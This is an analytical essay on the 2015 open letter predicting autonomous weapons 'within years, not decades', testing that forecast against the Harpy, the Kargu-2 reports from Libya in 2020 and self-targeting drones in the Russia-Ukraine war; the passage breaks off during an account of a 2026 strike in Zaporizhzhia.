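# The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and its forecast of "years, not decades"

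## What the 2015 letter said and how its forecast can be tested

The open letter on autonomous weapons is a four-paragraph statement that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics released on 28 July 2015. They predicted that weapons able to pick and attack targets by themselves would become feasible to deploy "within years, not decades". They warned that a global arms race would follow if any major military power pressed ahead with developing them, and called for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind. Campaigners and newspapers usually call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats prefer "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), a term with no definition that all states accept.

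In 2014, states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. People who understood the software tried to influence those talks with the letter.

### How the letter came about

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke as an expert at the CCW meeting of April 2015. Part of his job was to judge whether anyone could build an autonomous weapon yet, and the estimates he heard varied widely. Russell (2022) recalls that arms control advocates, including Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, talked of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought that some degree of autonomy was probably achievable already in some scenarios. Russell himself thought that all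 the parts existed and somebody only had to put them together. Small aircraft were on sale, the software in self-driving cars could track people and vehicles on video, and remotely piloted drones already carried weapons.

Before the letter appeared, Russell had used its central sentence, in nearly the same words, in his part of *Robotics* (2015), a comment published in *Nature* that May in which four researchers set out their concerns about intelligent machines. The forecast began as one expert's judgement, made soon after he had assessed the question for the UN, and thousands of colleagues then endorsed it by signing the letter.

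Russell announced the letter with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped organise the letter, as its co-founder Max Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). FLI also hosts the text and verifies the signatures.

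On the day of the launch, Walsh wrote in The Conversation that more than 1,000 leading researchers had signed. In a post dated 29 July 2015, Tegmark reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), which the campaign later updated. In 2022 Russell gave the figures as 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. In 2026 the page that hosts the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), showed 34,378 signatures in all. Famous signatories such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak drew most of the press attention, but any authority the forecast has comes from the AI and robotics researchers, who made up only about one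 in seven signatories on Russell's figures.

The forecast period starts in July 2015, when the letter came out. FLI's page gives 9 February 2016 as the publication date, but a note on the same page dates the announcement to 28 July at the 2015 conference, and a copy circulated by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has the same date of issue.

### What the text claims

The letter opens with a definition: "Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human intervention." "Engage" here means "attack." Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, who criticized the letter in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), traced this wording to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive and noticed that the signatories had shortened it. The directive covers weapons that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without "further" intervention by an operator.

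The missing words matter because, taken literally, "without human intervention" describes no weapon, since people build every weapon and decide to use it. Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher, made this objection two days after the launch in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), arguing that programmers, commanders and governments are all humans in the loop. Russell restores the missing words in his later account, where he compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves and cannot know in advance what positions it will face. On this view, a weapon is autonomous if, after a human has sent it off, it picks its target from what its sensors detect.

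Even after the repair, the letter does not settle whether weapons that choose their own targets while a person watches and can stop them count as autonomous. The Pentagon counted them as autonomous. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a primer from the month of Russell's testimony, puts them under a separate heading, "human-supervised".

After the definition, the letter gives the example of armed quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) that hunt for people who fit "certain pre-defined criteria" and kill them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". These exclusions depend on who chooses the targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A cruise missile can fly for hours with nobody steering it. But *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015)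 explains that a person has already chosen the place it will hit, and the automation only gets it there.

The same reasoning applies to the drones that appear later, in the war between Russia and Ukraine. With last-mile guidance, a human chooses the target and software then steers the drone to it through the end of the flight, so the drone doesn't meet the definition. A self-targeting drone does, because humans send it to an area where its own software picks what to strike.

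Ganascia and colleagues thought the quadcopter example better suited to the tabloid press, because the signatories never stated the criteria for choosing targets. The complaint is fair, since how hard the forecast is to fulfil depends on those criteria. A drone that attacks anything that moves needs no AI, while one that must find a particular person who is trying to hide needs a great deal. A year after the letter, Horowitz (2016) thought simple autonomous weapons were already possible, but that robots able to tell a person with a rifle from a person with a stick were "on the horizon".

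The forecast is that deployment is "practically if not legally — feasible within years, not decades". The words "practically if not legally" make the forecast much easier to meet, because deployment need not be legal. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep the harm in proportion to the military aim. Ganascia and colleagues argued that nobody knows how to turn these principles into software, and that this difficulty would delay the feared weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". They asked, for instance, how a machine could tell child soldiers from children playing at war when people cannot do so from photographs.

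They may well be right about that, but the argument applies mostly to *lawful* autonomous weapons. An army that does not mind killing the wrong people can deploy a machine that makes such mistakes. Russell's point about reliability is similar. A self-driving car must not make errors, whereas he thinks a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and in an interview with Crowder (2017) he accepted 50%. The two sides were largely estimating when different kinds of weapons would arrive.

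The signatories also predicted an arms race, and people easily confuse this prediction with the forecast of "years, not decades". They wrote that a global race was "virtually inevitable" if a major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, and that the weapons would end up as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. This prediction is conditional, so it would fail only if a major power pushed ahead and no race followed. If every power had held back, nobody could have tested it.

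The second is the closing call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the idea that a person should exercise enough judgement over each use of force, however one measures that. The call is a recommendation, so it cannot be tested as a forecast. The proposed ban is also narrower than the definition of autonomous weapons, since a defensive weapon can meet the definition without being banned.

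### Three readings of the forecast

On the weakest reading, the signatories predicted that somebody would be able to build and field such a weapon. A working weapon in an army's stores would confirm this, even if nobody ever fired it. On a stronger reading, they predicted that somebody would use one in war. On the strongest, they predicted that armies would use them routinely and in large numbers.

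The weakest reading fits the words best, because the sentence is about whether deployment is *feasible*. The letter called for a ban, so it would be strange to read it as predicting that the ban would fail. If states had agreed on a ban in 2016 and kept to it, the weapons would have stayed out of use and the forecast of feasibility could still have been correct. The other two readings are still worth testing, because the passage on the arms race makes little sense without routine use, and because most people who ask whether the letter "came true" want to know what has happened on real battlefields.

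Each reading of the forecast needs its own evidence. Feasibility is largely an engineering question. Russell, who was judging his own forecast, regarded it as nearly settled by December 2017, when he told Crowder that the technology was "already essentially feasible" and needed engineering effort but no research breakthrough. By 2022 he was writing that autonomous weapons existed and were in use in some conflicts at the time.

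A single confirmed use in combat would also establish feasibility, but such use is hard to confirm. In a news article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn observed that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone reported in Libya in 2020, looks the same whether a person or its software is in control, because the difference is in the programming. Footage of an explosion will not show whether a person or the software chose the target. Routine use is easier to detect in one respect, because large purchases and standard training leave traces. But these traces may show only that an army has weapons with a self-targeting mode, not that its soldiers use it.

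The letter gives no cut-off date for its forecast. It was released in July 2015, so 2020 and 2024 came five and nine years later, which clearly count as "years." The eleven years to 2026 are harder to classify because they are more than one decade but less than two. A strict reader could end the forecast period in July 2025, after one decade, while a lenient reader could extend it to July 2035, when the plural "decades" would first be accurate.

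The rival estimates show what the signatories were denying. Twenty to thirty years from 2015 means 2035 to 2045. In November 2017, after Russell had presented at another CCW meeting, the Russian ambassador told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, which means 2042 at the earliest. Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, was also doubtful. He told the news agency AFP for its launch report, *No sci-fi joke* (2015), that "we are far from making killer military robots". Compared with these views, a weapon that appeared in 2020, 2024 or even 2026 would count clearly in the letter's favour. The roboticists' forecast of 18 months was much bolder and would have run out by the end of 2016.

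### Was the forecast already true in 2015?

Galliott's second and more troublesome objection was that weapons of the kind described in the letter already existed. His example was the close-in weapon system, a rapid-fire gun that the Australian Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode it searches for a threat, assesses it and shoots it down.

Walsh replied within days in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation. He wrote that the ship's gun is defensive, while the letter calls for a ban only on offensive weapons. He added that it does not matter whether a weapon already exists, since anti-personnel mines existed before they were banned. These replies defend the ban but not the forecast, because the word "offensive" appears only in the letter's last sentence and not in its definition. Russell later drew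 a distinction that supports the forecast better, calling anti-missile systems autonomous but not lethal because they shoot at missiles, not people.

The Israeli Harpy is a harder case than any ship's gun. It is a loitering munition, a flying explosive that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) dates the start of its development to the 1980s. A crew launches it from a canister on a vehicle, and it flies by itself to a preset area, where it can stay in the air for up to nine hours. There it searches for radar signals on frequencies the crew has specified. When it finds a match, it homes in on the radar and destroys it, with no operator supervising the attack. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it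 as "fully autonomous". The catalogue lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users.

Walsh's answer does not cover the Harpy, because the Harpy attacks. Russell's distinction covers it only in part, because the Harpy targets radars, which are equipment but usually have a crew on a battlefield. The letter's exclusions do not apply either, since nobody pilots the Harpy remotely and, unlike a cruise missile, it does not fly to a point that a person has picked. The people who launch it know what class of target it will hit and roughly where, but not which one. Writing five months before the letter, Scharre and Horowitz found that it was the only weapon of its type then in operation. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies the catalogue, Bode and Watts note that analysts often describe the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, whereas the makers of many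 later loitering munitions say that an operator must approve each strike.

The best defence of the letter is that its signatories were worried about machines that find *people*, such as the quadcopter in their example, and that their forecast sentence opens with the state of AI technology. The Harpy needs no AI in that sense, because it compares a radio signal with a list. Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Recognising people from a camera is a different technical problem that puts different people at risk, and it was still unsolved in 2015.

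The definition gives this reply very little support. It refers to "targets", which can be radars as well as people, and it does not require AI. It introduces the quadcopters with "might include", so they are an example rather than a limit. Scharre and Horowitz give the reply some indirect support. They advised that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, since the debate concerns weapons that mostly do not exist yet. But they allowed for rare exceptions, and the Harpy alone is such an exception. On the definition alone, the objection succeeds, and the forecast is worth little because it was already true when it was made.

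Restricting the test to weapons that target people still leaves at least one early candidate. In his answer to Galliott, Walsh, one of the letter's organisers, cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas. He wrote that in its automatic mode it identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away without human intervention. If so, the gun already selected human targets, but the evidence is disputed. Scharre and Horowitz found that some sources describe an autonomous mode under human supervision, while others state that a person must authorise the gun to fire. The gun is also fixed in place and guards a strip of land that people know not to enter, unlike a machine that goes out looking for people.

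The forecast can be tested if the letter's definition is read together with its example, the quadcopter. The prediction is then of a weapon that moves through an area, uses AI to recognise people and attacks them without a human having chosen them. A drone whose camera software picks out a tank or a truck fits the definition and depends on the sort of AI the signatories had in mind, so it is much better evidence for their forecast than the Harpy, a radar-seeker from the 1980s. But it targets vehicles rather than people, so it is still not the quadcopter they described.

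## The Kargu-2 reports from Libya, 2020

In May 2021 news outlets began to report that the Kargu-2, a drone much like the one in the letter's example, had already been used in war. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter loitering munition from the Turkish state-owned company STM. According to STM (2026), a single soldier can carry it and deploy it within a minute. An operator can fly it manually, but STM also advertised a mode in which onboard machine-learning software responds to "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that STM designed the Kargu-2 to attack people, unlike the Harpy, which targets radars.

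The Kargu-2 reports concern the last phase of Libya's civil war. Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, had attacked Tripoli in April 2019, and at first his side controlled the air over most of the country. In November 2019 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli signed a security agreement with Turkey, which then sent frigates, air-defence systems, drones and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the Tripoli government announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. Its forces broke out of the city and had driven Haftar's troops away from it by early June. Libya was under a UN arms embargo throughout, and the Security Council had a panel of experts to investigate violations. The account of the Kargu-2 comes from the panel's 548-page report, delivered in March 2021 (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021).

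### What the Panel wrote

The passage is two sentences in paragraph 63, part of an account of how Turkish equipment changed the war. The Panel first wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones with human pilots on the ground, such as the Bayraktar TB2, or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems", for which its examples were the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions". In the second sentence, it wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

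The Panel evidently believed that weapons like the Kargu-2 took part in the attacks. In paragraph 64, it wrote that retreating units faced "continual harassment" from the piloted drones *and* the autonomous systems. The "or" in the first sentence, read strictly, leaves open that piloted drones made all the attacks, but that reading is probably too strict. The Panel did not write anywhere in the passage that a weapon like the Kargu-2 attacked in its autonomous mode. A drone that does not require a data link can still have one, and an operator can use it to choose the target.

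An attack without a link would not by itself meet the letter's definition, since a drone with last-mile guidance can also finish its flight after the connection drops. Only the word "find" implies that the drones looked for targets themselves.

The Panel also used its terms loosely. It called the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition", not a lethal autonomous weapons system, in its table of embargo violations and in the title of the annex on the drone. The same table lists a Harpy, which does select its own targets, so "other loitering munitions" may have included a weapon that fits the definition better than the Kargu-2.

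The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. Press accounts usually put the event in March 2020; WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, described "a March 2020 skirmish". The offensive began in March, but the Panel wrote only that targets were "subsequently" hunted down. It said it identified the Kargu-2 transfer on 27 May 2020, two months into the offensive.

Some of the confusion about deaths comes from paragraph 64, where the Panel called the two kinds of drone a "highly effective combination" against the Pantsir S-1, a truck-mounted air-defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. The next sentence begins, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". James Vincent of The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprints, took the casualties to be Haftar's troops. But an air-defence system in a passive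 electro-optical role tracks aircraft by camera with its radar off, so the Panel was describing the loss of Pantsirs. Their crews may well have died with them, though the Panel did not state that, or say which weapon destroyed which vehicle.

Paragraph 65 credits Turkey's "advanced military technology" with a decisive part in Haftar's defeat and adds nothing about who or what chose the targets.

Reporters differed in how much they inferred from the UN Panel's account. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and added that the UN experts implied soldiers had probably died. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) more cautiously noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed.

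### Where the claim came from

The Panel's evidence is hard to judge from outside because its footnotes do not show whether it spoke to anyone who had operated a Kargu-2 or seen one strike. Trimble wrote in the Aviation Week article *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* that a footnote attributes the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source. The footnote exists, but its mark is at the end of paragraph 63, after a sentence about the jamming of Haftar's own drones. The Panel may have meant it to cover the whole paragraph. If it did not, the Kargu-2 sentence's only reference is to the annex, an infographic about the drone. An earlier footnote, which appears to cover the whole account of the fighting, lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary.

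The Panel also had little reason to find out which mode the operators used. It was investigating breaches of the arms embargo, and Turkey would have broken the embargo by sending the drones to Libya even if soldiers had flown them all manually. The report's two sentences of background are weak evidence for a historic first, even if its findings on the shipments are reliable.

The other main evidence for autonomous use is STM's advertising, which shows what the company wanted buyers to believe. Arms makers have a motive to exaggerate what their weapons can do, but after the story broke, STM had a motive to play down the drone's autonomy. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia, according to EurAsian Times, that the drone does not use autonomous technology to attack. He said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone carries it out. Shephard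 Media's headline, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, went further than its article, which reported that STM denied the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. STM could deny that use without contradicting its own brochure, but it could not deny the capability without doing so.

Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, explicitly distinguished what the drone can do from how Turkey uses it. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." He then insisted that a human controls the flight to the target and gives the final order, and that Turkey never engages a target it has not identified with complete certainty. Demir was describing the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces. Trimble, however, read the Panel as reporting that the Tripoli government's forces operated the drones,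 and Demir's assurance does not obviously apply to them.

So the denials are no better as evidence than the advertising. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats a contractor's grand claims about AI with the same suspicion as a malign actor's assurances that a human is always in the loop. Demir's admission is stronger evidence than either, since he made it while trying to play the story down.

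### Did anyone switch the mode on?

Zachary Kallenborn, the drone analyst whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew attention to the passage, told The Verge that the Panel's text "heavily implies" that machine-learning systems were used in the attack. The phrase "were programmed" best supports his reading, because it describes what somebody had done to these particular drones rather than what a buyer could do with them.

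Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 "is open to being used in an autonomous way" but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

Kallenborn's position was close to McDonald's. His Bulletin article said only that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said that the Kargu-2 could certainly attack people autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He thought the remaining question was whether a single operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans. Kallenborn considered this likelier than McDonald did, but neither claimed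 to know.

McDonald's caution seems right, because almost nothing that investigators could collect would settle the matter. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so a soldier who sees one dive cannot tell whether anyone is watching through its camera. Investigators can identify the model from wreckage, which is enough for an embargo investigation, but UNIDIR warned that even taking a weapon apart will not always show what it can do. Learning from the parts what the drone had been doing on a particular flight would be harder still. A log from the operator's control unit, a recording of the radio traffic, or testimony from the operator would be better evidence, but the people who could provide the log or the testimony would most likely have good reason to keep quiet.

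In its commentary, UNIDIR judged it "impossible to say" whether Libya had crossed the threshold, partly because technical details were lacking and partly because the answer depended on the definition of an autonomous weapon. If the drones could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by details such as faces, as the manufacturer claimed, they would count as autonomous under most definitions. If they only locked on to a target and tracked it by video, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR guessed that the Kargu-2 fell in between. It could probably tell people from cars and buildings, but could not set priorities, change tactics or apply the laws of war, and its operators still "programmed" the mission.

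That is a higher bar than the 2015 letter set. The letter's definition did not require a weapon to plan tactics or understand the law, and on the sensible reading, programming and launching a drone does not count as human intervention in the attack. If a Kargu-2 flew over a road near Tripoli, classified a shape as a person and dived on it without anyone having chosen that person as a target, it was an autonomous weapon in the letter's sense, however crude its software. Under that definition, the doubt about Libya is almost entirely about what happened there.

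### Later statements

Nothing that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, STM or the UN has published since then has removed the doubt. The Panel issued a correction on 18 May 2021, but it concerned a dispute about letters to Italy and came before the press had noticed the Kargu-2.

STM now speaks much more openly about autonomy. In a 2025 press release, it described a Kargu that homes in on radio signals as "fully autonomous", though such a weapon is more like the Harpy than like a machine that recognises people. In May 2026, at a Turkish military exercise, 20 Kargus took off under one operator, flew to the area by themselves and detonated anti-personnel warheads on their targets. Güleryüz, who in 2021 had stressed the operator's button, praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". According to STM, drones in the swarm can tell personnel from vehicles and attack whichever suits their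 warhead.

This makes it harder to believe that STM objected in principle to weapons that choose their own targets. But it is weak evidence about Libya, because the company had six years to improve the software and the swarm was on an exercise range, not in combat. STM also called the targets "designated", which leaves some doubt about how much the swarm chose for itself even in the exercise.

The UN's leadership has not treated Libya as a confirmed case. On 25 August 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning letting machines target people autonomously. Their wording implies that they did not think a Turkish drone had crossed the line in 2020. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international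 rules* (2026), reported that neither organisation had confirmed battlefield use of autonomous weapons. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that some armies already use fully autonomous systems, such as anti-missile guns on warships, but that none is known to have been used against people. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) identifies a later attack in Ukraine, rather than the one in Libya, as "probably" the first such killing.

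### What Libya adds to the test

If the signatories predicted only that somebody would be able to field such a weapon, the Kargu-2 is good evidence that they were right. Within five years of the letter, an armed quadcopter that its maker sold as able to find and attack people was in a war zone, and a senior Turkish official agreed that the capability could be fielded. There is no independent measure of how well the software worked, but the forecast was about what was feasible "practically if not legally", which is a low standard. Nasu doubted that a Kargu-2 could recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, a serious legal problem when the targets are retreating. He also thought that an army could avoid nearly all the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians by sending the drone only where no civilians were expected. Such a weapon could therefore be usable in those places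 long before it was usable in a town.

The reports from Libya do not establish that anyone used such a weapon in war. The Panel's wording makes autonomous use plausible, and Kallenborn may be right that it happened, but there is no identified strike, no known victim and no evidence of which mode the drones were in. The claim that the forecast came true in combat in 2020 is based on two ambiguous sentences.

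The case offers almost no evidence of routine use on a large scale. The Panel did not estimate how many Kargu-2s reached Libya or how often they attacked, and drones with human pilots carried out some of the "continual harassment" it described.

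## Drones that choose their targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have had far more evidence than the UN Panel had in Libya. They have recovered drones with their computers intact, and a few people who build such weapons have described how they work.

Attack drones in this war differ in how long a human controls them. With the simplest, a pilot watches the drone's camera and steers it into the target, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. With last-mile guidance, the pilot's job ends once the drone locks on to a target. Only self-targeting drones, which need no pilot, meet the letter's definition of autonomous weapons.

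### Why jamming favoured autonomy

Radio jamming is the main reason both armies wanted drones that depend less on a pilot. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Ukraine turned to machine vision because its drones kept losing the pilot's signal before reaching their targets.

The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, uses last-mile guidance to get around this problem. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has studied both sides' drones. According to its *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Molniya's operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows it through the camera as a high-contrast moving shape. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues the attack. The software does not identify the target as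 a tank or a van, and does not have to, because a person has already chosen it.

But last-mile guidance still needs a working link until the pilot has locked on. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch. Another said in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. A pilot who loses the picture before the drone gets close enough cannot lock on. A self-targeting drone avoids this problem because it can fly without a radio, which leaves the enemy no control signal to jam. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have themselves become prime targets, which gives armies another reason to do without them.

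Jamming did not make self-targeting drones inevitable, because there were other ways to counter it. Both armies also adopted fibre-optic drones, which are immune to jamming and leave the pilot in full control, although the weight of the cable reduces range and payload. Russia has also found ways to extend its radio links, which is relevant to the strikes on Kyiv.

### Last-mile guidance at scale

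In the first half of 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gave a hit rate of around 10 to 20% for Ukrainian drones under manual control and 70 to 80% for those that navigate by themselves, including on the final approach to the target. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones could often succeed with one or two.

These are rough estimates. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and the manufacturers had products to sell. It also counted a strike as a success if the drone came down within a "reasonable radius" of the target. CSIS also said that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the low end of its own ranges, since a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. A Ukrainian developer who had tested machine vision for almost two years was less impressed,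 telling reporters in May 2025 that it was still "raw" and worked poorly on small front-line drones. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Both armies bought the software in quantity, though its true hit rate is uncertain. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. By September 2025 Russia was launching about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones a month, and CSIS found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic AI functions.

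The largest figure is for the Hornet, a loitering munition made by Perennial Autonomy, a US company that grew out of a project founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in the three months to 2 September 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source.

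### Who chooses the Hornet's target?

These figures alone would show routine use of autonomous weapons if the Hornet picked its own targets, but in the more detailed accounts a person picks them. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, the software marks the objects it has recognised on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which one to engage. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, also reported that an operator approves the target before the strike, over a Starlink satellite connection. The Janes reference entry describes a tracking system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which sounds as if the drone chooses what to attack, but a drone can detect a truck without deciding to attack it.

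A Russian drone designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, disagrees. In an interview reported by Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, he told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code, so the drone might hit a bus full of children. He offered no recovered code or component as evidence, and Russian state television had an obvious interest in the story. But a source in Russia's own security services, speaking about Ukraine's drones in general, told the news agency Tass that most fly preset routes to their targets and that some of those sent against valuable targets stay under active control, which means a human has picked the target in both cases.

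The Hornet's operator may not always be able to approve its targets. Ukrainian troops valued the drone on the supply roads around Donetsk because, as Trench Art explains, Russia had covered those roads in jamming that stops drones reliant on satellites or a distant operator. The Hornet has several ways to stay in touch with its operator, including unusual radio frequencies, so approval may usually be possible, but these accounts do not establish what it does when every link fails. On present evidence, its software proposes targets and its operator accepts or rejects them, so it does not meet the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon.

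That approval may be a weak check. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cites a warning from two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that operators tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than their own judgement. As the suggestions come faster, the operator has less time to check each one and may end up merely pressing the button. A drone used that way would still fall outside the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it might not meet the standard of meaningful human control.

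### The test near Chasiv Yar, 2024

The earliest reported attack by self-targeting drones in this war became public about two years after it happened. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who had spoken at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He described a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine, in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator mode" to search for targets and attack them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Crews who later flew piloted drones over the area concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

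If this is accurate, it is an instance of the letter's own example, nine years after the letter. Unlike in the Libyan case, someone on the launching side states that the autonomous mode was on.

Still, Kokhanovskyy is the only named source, and he sells drone technology, so he gains from a reputation for being first. But he was describing something that Ukraine's stated policy forbids, at an event that Ukraine's own embassy hosted, so he is less likely to have made it up entirely. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers confirmation unlikely.

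The deaths are harder to establish than the launch. The drones sent no video, so nobody watched them strike, and Russian soldiers around Chasiv Yar in 2024 could have been killed in many other ways. A crew that finds two bodies and a wrecked truck some time later cannot be sure which weapon was responsible. It is also unclear why the test was apparently not repeated. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping a human in the loop, but the ban on such attacks would be an equally good explanation.

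### Russia's V2U

There is evidence that Russia has repeatedly used drones that choose their own targets. The V2U is a small Russian winged drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Its computer is a Jetson Orin, a module that the US chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in images. CSIS concluded in 2026 that with the V2U, Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

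The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed a swarm of six Russian drones with differently coloured wings on 18 May 2025. The institute did not use the name V2U, but the description matches. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six, and the drones needed no operator to authorise the final strike. If all of them chose their own targets, Russia was routinely using autonomous weapons by the middle of 2025.

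One reason for doubt is that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to a mobile phone network, so an operator may well have been able to see through the camera and intervene. Only the drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

This timing also weakens the evidence from the most striking incident in the CSIS study. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection and even as a group decision. But the attack came before the June and July interceptions, and if those seven drones also carried modems, a person could have sent them there. CSIS is more careful about the swarming: it infers from footage that the drones recognise one another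 by their wing markings, but says it cannot confirm this.

The later V2Us are better evidence. Once a drone without a modem has launched, no operator can choose a target for it, and it carries a camera, a capable computer and software for recognising vehicles and people. It could use these just to find its way to a building that somebody had marked in advance, but that seems an odd use for an object detector, and Ukrainian specialists also reported that the drones selected targets independently. The later V2Us therefore likely chose their own targets.

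### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case is a strike on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. A Molniya drone flying towards the station hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that no human had been guiding the drone.

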